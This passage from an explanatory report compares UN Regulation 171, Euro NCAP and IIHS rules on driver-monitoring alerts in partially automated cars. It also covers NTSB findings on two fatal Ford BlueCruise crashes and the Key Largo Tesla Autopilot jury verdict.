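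The stop can therefore begin as late as 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 50 km/h, a car covers 69 metres before the first alert and 250 metres before the stop begins. Manufacturers may have the car act sooner or skip steps.

Warnings about hands follow a separate, slower sequence. The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with their hands off it, or ten if the camera confirms that their eyes are on the road. If the driver still doesn't hold the wheel, a sound or vibration must follow within ten more seconds.

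The rules in UN Regulation 79 that this regulation is replacing were much weaker. As Mütze explains, the car had to check only for hands on the wheel. It could wait 15 seconds before showing a message and 30 before sounding an alarm. The automation switched itself off after a minute, in which a car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres. Switching off is also a poor last resort because it leaves an unresponsive driver in a moving car that nobody is steering.

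Some cars also warn the driver with a short, sharp tap of the brakes before they start to stop. A driver can feel this braking pulse without looking at the dashboard, even if loud music drowns out the alarm. In the IIHS tests, one Nissan system pulsed the brakes about 21 seconds after the driver stopped paying attention.

The last step is lockout, which keeps the automation off for the rest of the trip, so a driver who ignores the alerts loses the convenience. Regulation 171 requires lockout no later than the second time that prolonged inattention makes the car begin to stop. A driver could therefore ignore every alert, wake up as the car slowed for the first time, and turn the system back on.

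Later amendments change which checks apply. The first set, binding since September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), lets some systems skip the hands-on request, which makes the car depend much more on its camera (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). The second set, adopted in June 2026, strengthens the monitoring and warning rules but also extends hands-off use. During the negotiations, Norway's representative welcomed the monitoring changes but worried that the extensions would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

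### How Euro NCAP defines distraction

Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away but does not set a limit on how many are acceptable. Euro NCAP's Driver Engagement protocol (version 1.2, July 2026) sets one. The protocol is voluntary, but it affects a car's star rating. Driver monitoring is worth 25 points, 15 for distraction and 10 for sleepiness, impairment and unresponsiveness.

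| Driver's state | Definition |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Phone use | Repeated looks at a phone |
| Drowsiness | Above 7 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, or equivalent |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
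| Unresponsive | Eyes not back on the road 3 seconds after a distraction warning, or closed for 6 seconds or more |

The manufacturer sets the threshold within the three-to-four-second range. Once the driver exceeds it, the car must immediately show a warning and add a sound or vibration. This applies at 20 km/h and above, whether or not the automation is on.

The short-distraction rule is meant to catch drivers who repeatedly look away from the road but look back before they reach the long-distraction threshold. For example, a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 2.8 seconds and then at the road for half a second will have looked away for a total of ten seconds after about 11.5 seconds. Manufacturers may use other methods to detect this pattern, and they decide how long a driver must look at the road before the count restarts.

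Euro NCAP splits phone use into two tests, each worth 2.5 points. The basic test covers a phone in the lap, on the knee, on a dashboard mount or held low against the wheel. The advanced test covers glances made mainly with the eyes rather than the head ("lizard" movements) towards a phone held near the top of the wheel, in front of the instruments or against part of the windscreen. To pass either test, the car has to detect phone use in every position that test covers.

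If the driver does not respond, the car must give a distinct warning and begin an emergency manoeuvre within five seconds, slowing to a stop or to less than 10 km/h while staying under control. Counting all the steps, the car begins the manoeuvre no later than 11 or 12 seconds after the driver looks away, about six seconds sooner than Regulation 171 requires.

| | UN Regulation 171 (original text) | Euro NCAP (2026) | IIHS (2024) |
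|---|---|---|---|
| First alert, eyes off the road | 5 s | 3–4 s | 10 s |
| First alert, hands off the wheel | 5 s, or 10 s if eyes are on the road | No set time | 10 s |
| Car begins to slow down or stop | 18 s | 11–12 s | 35 s |
| Lockout | At the latest, after a second emergency stop begins | Extra points for lockout after three distractions in 30 minutes | After the driver ignores the alerts |

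In the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez began her last look down about six seconds before impact, and the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 71 km/h. An alert after three seconds would have left her about 1.9 seconds to start braking in time to stop, and an alert after four seconds about 0.9. An alert after five seconds would have come too late to stop, with the car 20 metres away, and she was already looking up by then. Drivers in takeover experiments often needed two seconds or more to respond, so even the earliest of these alerts might only have reduced the speed of the impact.

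Counting short looks might have helped more. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, so a system that counted these looks would probably have warned her well before she reached Herzberg. But over the whole trip she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, only just above the limit of ten seconds in every thirty, or 33 per cent. A driver can therefore be inattentive for nearly a third of a journey and stay within the limit.

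Euro NCAP allows manufacturers to wait longer before responding to inattention when the automation is on, although drivers are more inclined to look away then. For example, a three-second threshold may become 4.5 seconds. The threshold must depend on the situation, such as whether pedestrians or cyclists are nearby, and in at least one critical situation it must be as strict as in manual driving. This helps when the car has detected a pedestrian, but in a silent failure it may not have, so it can't shorten the threshold for that pedestrian.

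Most of the evidence for the score comes from the manufacturer, which submits a dossier showing that its system works for ages 16 to 80, all skin tones, and light levels from night to full sun. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) describes how laboratories check a sample. A test driver wearing a randomly chosen cap, hat, pair of dark sunglasses or face mask looks at a set spot while driving straight at 20 to 80 km/h, and the laboratory times the warning. These checks can confirm that the thresholds work as claimed, but they are less useful for judging how well the system monitors a slumped driver on a twisting street, or a kind of face that the manufacturer's tests covered poorly.

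### The IIHS ratings

IIHS set much looser time limits, but most of the cars it tested still failed. In March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 partial automation systems poor, two marginal (those on the GMC Sierra and Nissan Ariya), one acceptable (Teammate on the Lexus LS) and none good.

Engineers tested the systems by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, looking down and letting go of the wheel, then ignoring the alerts. To pass, a car had to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within ten seconds, and add a third or start to slow down before 20 seconds. Lexus Teammate started its alerts after four seconds and slowed the car after 16. Seven of the systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds.

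IIHS also wanted the car to call for help if the driver never responded, and to lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. Only General Motors' system slowed the car in time, called for help and locked the driver out. One Lexus system and two Genesis systems took no emergency action.

Other tests covered ways a driver might defeat the safeguards or lose them without noticing. Volvo's Pilot Assist switched off without an alert when the driver unbuckled the seat belt, so a driver who unbuckled to reach for a bag might not have known that they now had to steer. Both Genesis systems failed every requirement on seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention.

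These results date from early 2024, and the Tesla software tested predated a recall in December 2023. IIHS expected quick improvements because in every category at least one system did well. The ratings measure how a car reacts when a tester deliberately ignores its alerts, whereas most inattentive drivers look up when something beeps. They also don't show that cars with better safeguards crash less.

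### Sharing the steering and showing what the car has detected

Cooperative steering is meant to keep drivers attentive, whereas alerts are meant to regain their attention after it has lapsed. It lets the driver adjust the car's position within the lane, to avoid a pothole or give a cyclist more room, without switching off the automation. IIHS favours it because switching off after every small correction gives drivers a reason to stop making them. In IIHS tests, General Motors' Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched off lane centring after any manual steering, which is one reason a car can do well on alerts but poorly on driver involvement.

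Euro NCAP tests how the automation responds to the driver's steering on a track at 72 km/h. A tester steers to within about 15 centimetres of the lane marking and back in one smooth movement, then repeats this with the automated steering off. In a second version, the car crosses the line by half a metre. The car gets full points for steering effort if the driver needs no more than 2.5 newton metres of torque, or if the automation adds no more than a third to the normal effort. Most of the points depend on whether the automation keeps assisting throughout the first manoeuvre and resumes by itself after the second.

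Regulation 171 permits cooperative steering but does not require it. It allows systems that take up to 50 newtons of force at the rim to override. On a wheel 37 centimetres across, that is about 9 newton metres, several times what Euro NCAP's best cars need. A driver swerving to avoid a child would probably pull that hard without thinking, but few would do so to give a cyclist another 20 centimetres of space.

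There is little direct evidence that cooperative steering keeps people attentive. The silent-failure experiments suggest that keeping hands on the wheel helps more when the car drifts than when it fails to brake for someone crossing. Cooperative steering can leave drivers unsure whether they or the car is steering after a correction, so the car needs to show this clearly.

Euro NCAP gives up to 20 points for a display that always shows whether the car is controlling its speed, its steering, both or neither, and whether it has detected a vehicle ahead. It gives another five for signalling changes clearly, including a sound or vibration when assistance drops. If the display doesn't show the lorry in front, the driver has an early clue that the car may not brake for it. Euro NCAP gives no points for showing a pedestrian or cyclist, although drivers on city streets need that information. The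 protocol is for highways and roads between towns, and its only tests with pedestrians and cyclists have them travelling along the road in the same direction as the car.

The displays that seemed to help drivers in the Guangzhou experiment were on the windscreen. Drivers have to take their eyes off the street to read a dashboard display, and the original Regulation 171 counts looking at the dashboard as looking away. UN experts have since proposed treating it as attentive for up to three seconds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They sent the change for a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The change would spare drivers some unnecessary alerts, but a driver looking at a dashboard image of the road could miss a pedestrian stepping out.

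### Do alerts restore attention or train drivers to satisfy the sensor?

The alerts have both effects, and which is larger probably depends on what the driver has to do to stop them. A driver can stop a torque sensor's alert by tugging the wheel without looking up, but stopping a camera's alert requires looking at the road, which is at least part of what the driver should be doing.

The month-long trials fit this. The Tesla drivers got better at responding to the torque sensor's reminders, but they also looked away from the road more often around each one. Drivers in the last group of the Volvo S90 trial, who got the most insistent reminders to hold the wheel, rarely let go of it but were often doing something else.

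Gaze-based reminders, combined with clearer instructions, kept drivers' eyes on the road in Volvo's test-track experiment, though many still crashed. But the experiment lasted only half an hour. Drivers who use a camera-based system for months may learn its timing, as the Tesla drivers learned the torque sensor's, and look away for four seconds at a time, glancing up before the fifth. Regulation 171 lets a car treat the driver as attentive again after as little as 0.2 seconds of looking at the road. A driver can notice a van in that time but can't work out whether someone is about to walk out from behind it. The regulation also calls for a longer look when the situation requires one, and for a response to repeated glances, but how well this works depends on the thresholds each manufacturer chooses.

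To find out whether alerts make drivers more attentive, researchers would need to film drivers over months, both around the time of alerts and between them, and compare cars with different reset times. They should test lockout in a similar way, because it gives drivers a reason to avoid the last alert in the sequence but not the first, and it did not deter the one Tesla driver who was locked out repeatedly.

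### False alarms against missed lapses

Mütze argues that the limit on looking away should be two seconds, or 3.5 at most, rather than five. He cites a 2006 study of driving in ordinary traffic by Klauer and colleagues, in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That study predates modern Level 2 systems, which reduce the danger of drifting out of lane during a long look at a phone but do much less to protect a pedestrian the car has not detected.

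The main argument against a short limit is that drivers will come to hate it. When most drivers are attentive most of the time, even an accurate system produces many false alarms. Suppose a driver is inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and the camera flags 90 per cent of the inattentive moments but also 5 per cent of the attentive ones. Slightly more than half its alerts would be false. People who are used to false alarms respond more slowly to real ones, or turn the system off.

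Euro NCAP tries to limit both problems. Drivers must not be able to switch off monitoring with a single push of a button or make it less sensitive, and it comes back on at the start of every trip. Testers also drive each car on public roads and record every alert they get while watching the road or wide awake. If these alerts are seriously annoying, Euro NCAP can withhold the points. It also lets some cars silence distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car also responds to distraction in other ways. This is a large concession because the drivers who most need a second warning may not get one.

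False alarms are a bigger problem in town, because good drivers there have to look away from the road ahead. A driver turning right across a cycle lane should check the mirror, the side window and the pavement, but a crude system would treat those glances as distraction. Euro NCAP therefore gives no points for warnings when a driver looks at mirrors or instruments for too long. Regulation 171 lets each manufacturer define which areas matter for driving and when.

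The EU has a separate rule on distraction warnings, which applies to cars with or without automation. It requires a warning after 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h but allows six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h, long enough for a car doing just under 50 km/h to travel about 80 metres. Mütze is right that the longer limit makes no sense in town. Drivers' need to check for cyclists doesn't justify it because, as he points out, the rule requires cars to detect only long looks towards the lap or feet. His complaint that Regulation 171's five seconds are a step back is true only above 50 km/h, because on a 30 km/h street they are an improvement on six.

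A car can also respond to a distracted driver in a way the driver won't notice if the look away was harmless. Under the Euro NCAP protocol, a car can earn points if, within a second of the driver looking away, it adjusts its collision warning or emergency braking to start at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, and braking hard over that extra distance would be enough to turn a 22 km/h impact into a stop. However, the car can meet the requirement by making only the warning earlier, and only for cars and motorcycles ahead of it, so it can earn these points without reacting any sooner to a pedestrian.

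## Two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free system

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise drove into stationary cars at night, and three people died. In both crashes, the system rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both investigations.

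BlueCruise is a Level 2 system with two modes. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped motorways. The hands-required mode works on most roads with clear lane markings, and the car also checks for turning force on the wheel. Both cars were in hands-free mode.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on Interstate 10 hit the back of a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The limit was 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. The Honda rolled onto its roof and its driver died, while the Ford driver had minor injuries.

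The Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times Texas's legal limit. That may be why he had stopped there, but the NTSB could not determine the reason. The Ford driver, a 44-year-old man, showed no signs of intoxication when police checked him. He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

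The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could at least have started to avoid the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and a driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time. However, drivers on a nearly empty motorway don't expect a stationary car, and they can take a moment to see that a car ahead isn't moving.

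### Six looks in five seconds

The car alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds without a break. At the second alert, the Honda was still about 270 metres ahead, more than four times the distance the Ford needed to stop. He had enough warning to avoid the crash, but he was looking at the screen again within three seconds.

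He got no further alert because of how BlueCruise measures distraction. A timer runs while the driver looks away from the road and triggers an alert at five seconds. Looking at the road for 0.2 seconds normally resets the timer. The original UN Regulation 171 also allows a reset after a look that short.

The table shows where the driver looked in the last five seconds, according to the car's record. The last column shows what an alternative design, explained below, would have measured.

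| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration | Ford's timer at the end | Two-second buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.0 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | Empty from 2.2 s before impact |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Empty from 0.8 s before impact |
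| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 0.2 s |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but the timer never got near its limit. Each look was shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car screens. With this timer, a driver could in principle look away for 4.8 of every five seconds for an entire trip without getting an alert.

A 0.4-second glance is rarely long enough for a driver to recognise an unexpected danger. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving. They could spot a hazard in less than half a second when half the clips contained one, but when only one clip in a hundred did, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. A stationary car on an open motorway is much more like the rare hazard than the common one.

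A system could instead keep a running balance of the driver's attention. Suppose the driver has a two-second buffer that drains while they look away and refills at the same rate while they look at the road, so a short look at the road restores only a little of it. The car issues an alert when the buffer is empty.

If the buffer had been full five seconds before the San Antonio crash, it would have run out 2.2 seconds before impact, with the Honda 73 metres ahead. The car needed about 57 metres to stop at 1 g, the braking rate the NTSB assumes for such a car on a dry road. The brakes also needed about 0.2 seconds to reach full force, so the driver would have had to respond within about 0.3 seconds to stop in time.

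Drivers took longer than that on average in a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites. They responded to a hazard in 1.5 seconds after a short look inside the car and in two seconds after a long one. A driver who took 1.5 seconds would have hit the Honda at about 63 mph instead of 75, and one who took two seconds would have hit it without slowing.

But the buffer was probably not full at that point, because the driver had just looked away for at least five seconds. Ford's remote data system sends a record when something changes, and its last record came six seconds before the crash. If that was when he looked back at the road, he could have regained at most one second of buffer. The buffer would then have run out at least four seconds before impact, and he would have had about two seconds in which he could start braking and still stop. That might have been just enough if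 he kept looking at the road after the alert.

The NTSB says he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Most of the first long look away came before those 30 seconds began, so a safer figure is at least 14 of the last 34. He might have reached Euro NCAP's limit of ten seconds away within 30, since the two long looks alone total ten seconds. But in the version of the protocol that the investigators describe, looking at the road for two seconds restarts the count. He may well have done that between the two alerts, and his known looks away after that could total as little as nine seconds.

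### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

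Both of the stopped drivers died. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver was getting out of his car.

The Ford driver, a 23-year-old woman, had been drinking. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. BlueCruise's camera checks only for distraction, and Ford's separate drowsiness detection works only during manual driving.

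A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, straight-edged object, probably a phone, at the top of the wheel. Phone records show that she was not calling or texting, but investigators could not examine the phone to see whether she was using an app. The evidence that the phone distracted her is therefore limited to the image and her failure to react, and alcohol could also explain that failure.

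Her speed left her less time to respond. The shape of the road gave a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away, a distance she would cover in about five seconds at 71 mph or eight at the 45 mph speed limit. Under the braking assumptions used for San Antonio, she had about 3.2 seconds to start braking and still stop in time, compared with about 6.7 at the speed limit.

In practice she had less, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her blocked her view until it swerved around the stopped cars. The car's forward-looking system kept only the last two seconds of data, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis moved out of the way. The NTSB still found that she had adequate opportunity to see the danger and start to avoid it. The evidence for that finding is good if the driver is going 45 mph, but weaker at 71 mph.

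### Why the camera missed the phone

The car alerted the driver for looking away 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds later it recorded that her eyes were back on the road. In the last five seconds, the system rated her as attentive with high confidence. Investigators wanted to know whether she could have been looking at her phone all that time.

In November 2024, investigators used a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, to test how its camera system classified the driver's gaze, which a display showed. A man sat in the same position as the driver in the camera image and held a phone at the top of the steering wheel, first upright and then sideways. They also asked him to look at markers on the windscreen and just below it.

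| What he looked at | How the system classified it |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Markers on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instruments, except that one reading flickered between the two with the phone sideways |

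The system's eye tracking was accurate enough to distinguish the windscreen from the dashboard in nearly every case. But it could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road, because the phone was between the driver's eyes and the road. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it could not detect anything held above the wheel.

The test used one man, three inches taller than the driver in the crash, in a parked car. It shows that she could have looked at her phone for as long as she liked without getting an alert, but it does not prove that she was looking at it.

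This problem may be harder to fix than the timer, which Ford could correct by changing how the software counts looks away. Detecting a phone held above the wheel might require a camera in a different place. Drivers can also avoid alerts by holding a phone there, much as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS trial learned to satisfy the steering-wheel sensor.

### Why neither car braked

Both cars were going too fast for their cruise control to respond to the stopped vehicles. Ford designed the system so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. At long range, sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stationary car, and braking hard unnecessarily on a motorway could cause a crash. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

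Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate. In Philadelphia, the car registered a stationary vehicle from its combined radar and camera data only 0.4 seconds before impact. Its confidence in the detection was zero on a scale of zero to five, and emergency braking required a five. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. Less is known about the San Antonio crash because the unit that should have stored the same data recorded nothing about it.

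Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to brake for a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed. The Mach-E had done well in emergency braking tests, but those tests were run at 50 mph or less. Both crashes involved silent failures, and the design relied on the driver to prevent a collision.

Automatic braking could have helped more than a late alert because it doesn't need a person to respond. The investigators calculated that if the car in San Antonio had started braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) before the Honda, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. That point is only 1.3 seconds before impact, almost a second later than the alert from a full two-second buffer.

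From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to have emergency braking that can avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the rule sets no minimum reduction in speed.

### What the NTSB wanted changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed partly to overreliance on the automation. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it also blamed the driver's speed, and Ford for allowing that speed.

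Ford already had a feature that could have limited the car's speed. Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the speed to match, but BlueCruise works without it. Drivers can also set the cruise control to allow 20 mph over the limit, which would have meant 65 mph in the roadworks.

The NTSB inferred that the feature was off because the car was going faster than that. This inference depends on the camera having read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph, and 72 mph would have been within the tolerance for that limit. Investigators thought the camera should have read such clearly visible signs, but the car kept no record of which limit it was using.

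They identified other weaknesses that did not cause these crashes. Drivers can switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and the hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph. The hands-free mode also stayed on in the roadworks without lowering its top speed or alerting the driver sooner than usual.

BlueCruise had features that the NTSB had asked other companies to add after earlier crashes, such as a camera and a block on hands-free driving outside suitable roads. It also allowed cooperative steering, which helps only if the driver chooses to steer. Neither driver was using it. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

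In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count short looks away over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time alerts so that drivers spend less time looking away. It also asked Ford to make BlueCruise require emergency braking and set tighter speed tolerances. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds.

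The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, but it cannot force anyone to act. Its recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so Ford could follow them in full without changing cars already on the road.

After the board's hearing on 31 March, Ford said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", ArcaMax reported. Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The first statement does not address the investigators' main criticism, which was of how Ford had designed the system. The statement about alcohol is misleading about the San Antonio crash, because the drunk driver was in the Honda and alcohol does not explain why the Ford driver was looking at a screen.

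According to CBT News, NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and that it had three BlueCruise investigations pending. CBT News also reported that the board concluded the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise.

Ford is meanwhile expanding the system. On 3 December 2026 it announced a second generation that will drive from motorway entrance to exit under the driver's supervision, starting with an electric pickup next year (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*). Ford says this lays the groundwork for point-to-point driving (Levin, *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*), which would require the car to handle city streets.

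### What applies to city streets

Much about these crashes was specific to motorways. At city speeds, the cruise control does not ignore stationary cars, and emergency braking has a better chance of working. The Mach-E can detect pedestrians and cyclists only up to 50 mph. This function could protect people on most city streets, but it could not have protected the man standing beside the Elantra, because the Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph. The 2029 rule will require new cars to avoid pedestrians in tests at up to about 45 mph. Drivers in town also expect to stop, whereas both of these drivers had little reason to expect a stopped car.

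The weaknesses in driver monitoring apply more directly to ordinary streets, because BlueCruise in these cars used the same camera and five-second timer in hands-required mode, which drivers can use on many such streets. The torque sensor does not make up for the camera's weaknesses, so a driver could hold a phone at the top of the wheel, steer with the other hand, and look at the phone all the way through a junction.

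A better timer could make more difference in town, because a car needs much less distance to stop at lower speeds. If a driver at 50 km/h looked away in the same pattern as the San Antonio driver while someone was standing in the road, an alert from a full two-second buffer would again come 2.2 seconds before impact. If the driver responded in 1.5 seconds, the car would hit the person at about 27 km/h instead of 50. At motorway speed, the same response would reduce the impact speed only from about 120 km/h to 101.

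The Honda was in view for 12 seconds, but a pedestrian may step out only a second or two before a car reaches them. The driver's longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres and a pedestrian can walk about two metres, from the kerb into the car's path. If a two-second buffer was full when the driver looked down, it would not have run out by the end of that look.

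## Tesla crashes that killed people outside the car

After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB could only ask Ford to make changes. A court can make a manufacturer pay damages, and NHTSA can seek a recall. Tesla has faced pressure from both the courts and NHTSA over crashes that killed people on foot. One crash involved Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers within a lane and controls the car's speed. Another involved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more advanced Level 2 system that also drives on city streets.

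### Key Largo, 25 April 2019

George McGee was a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida, near the end of a 100-mile commute. He had switched on Autopilot in his 2019 Model S on Card Sound Road, a poorly lit, two-lane rural road where people often walk and cars often stop at the roadside. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

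The road ended at a T-junction, where the car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts that both sides accept. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator. The next alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched off and showed a visual message.

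By then the car was 46 metres from the Tahoe and needed about 55 metres to stop under hard braking. Even a driver who braked at that instant would have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph. McGee was looking down, so he was unlikely to notice a silent message on a screen.

An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking."

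### Twenty-three lockouts in three months

In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts", Tesla's term for losing Autopilot after ignoring its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On his last trip in the car, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout.

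A lockout that lasts for the rest of the trip does little if the driver can start a new trip in a few seconds. It may still deter most people, since one driver caused most of the lockouts in the IIHS trial of the Model 3. But drivers like that one and McGee are the most important to stop, and the manufacturer can identify them from the record of warnings they ignored.

The car monitored McGee's attention through the steering wheel. According to Tesla, he was holding the wheel with one hand while searching for the phone with the other.

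McGee's expectations resembled those of the Volvo test drivers who watched their car drive into an obstacle. He testified that he knew Autopilot would not stop for signs and that stopping was his job, but that he thought the car would stop for a parked car. He said this after the crash, when he had an obvious reason to blame the car. Bloom cited this testimony when she ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

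### How the jury divided the fault

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot had three design defects: Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, monitored them only through the steering wheel, and did not make the car brake for objects outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers.

Tesla blamed McGee alone. Before the trial, it said that "no crash avoidance technology existed that could have prevented this tragic accident", according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). It has also said that its customers are "far safer" for having the choice to use Autopilot. That claim is about crash rates in general and does not show what happened on Card Sound Road.

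In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The jury assigned the other 67 per cent to McGee. He was not a defendant because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately, but the jury could still consider his share of the responsibility.

Lawyers call this comparative fault. The jury decides how much the victims lost, then what percentage of the blame each party bears, and the defendant pays only its own percentage of the losses. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, of which Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla's share for Benavides Leon's estate was $19.5 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

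The jury assigned McGee twice as much blame as Tesla, but it also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct. That brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Another jury had sided with Tesla in 2023, in the first trial over a claim that Autopilot caused a death, according to *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* (Nayak, 2023). However, like anyone walking or cycling near a car with Autopilot, Benavides Leon and Angulo had never agreed to rely on the system and could not have read its warnings.

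### Tesla's appeal

Tesla (2025) made its fullest case in a motion to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that "no other car in existence" would have stopped when its driver was telling it to go. It also said that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars showed none could have avoided a crash at his speed.

Tesla has the stronger argument on braking. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms, and that a car that brakes unnecessarily could be hit from behind.

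Tesla's argument is weaker on the other two defects. The Chamber's brief says only that restricting where Autopilot works and monitoring drivers by camera were "not widely available" in 2019, not that they were impossible. In 2017, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better. Keeping Autopilot off for longer after a strikeout would not have needed a new sensor.

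It is less certain that those changes would have saved Benavides Leon. Another expert for the plaintiffs, Mary Cummings, thought that a later Tesla recall, which added suspensions for misuse, would "probably" have left McGee without Autopilot that day. But she conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The jury's finding that Tesla was 33 per cent responsible does not measure how much Autopilot raised the risk.

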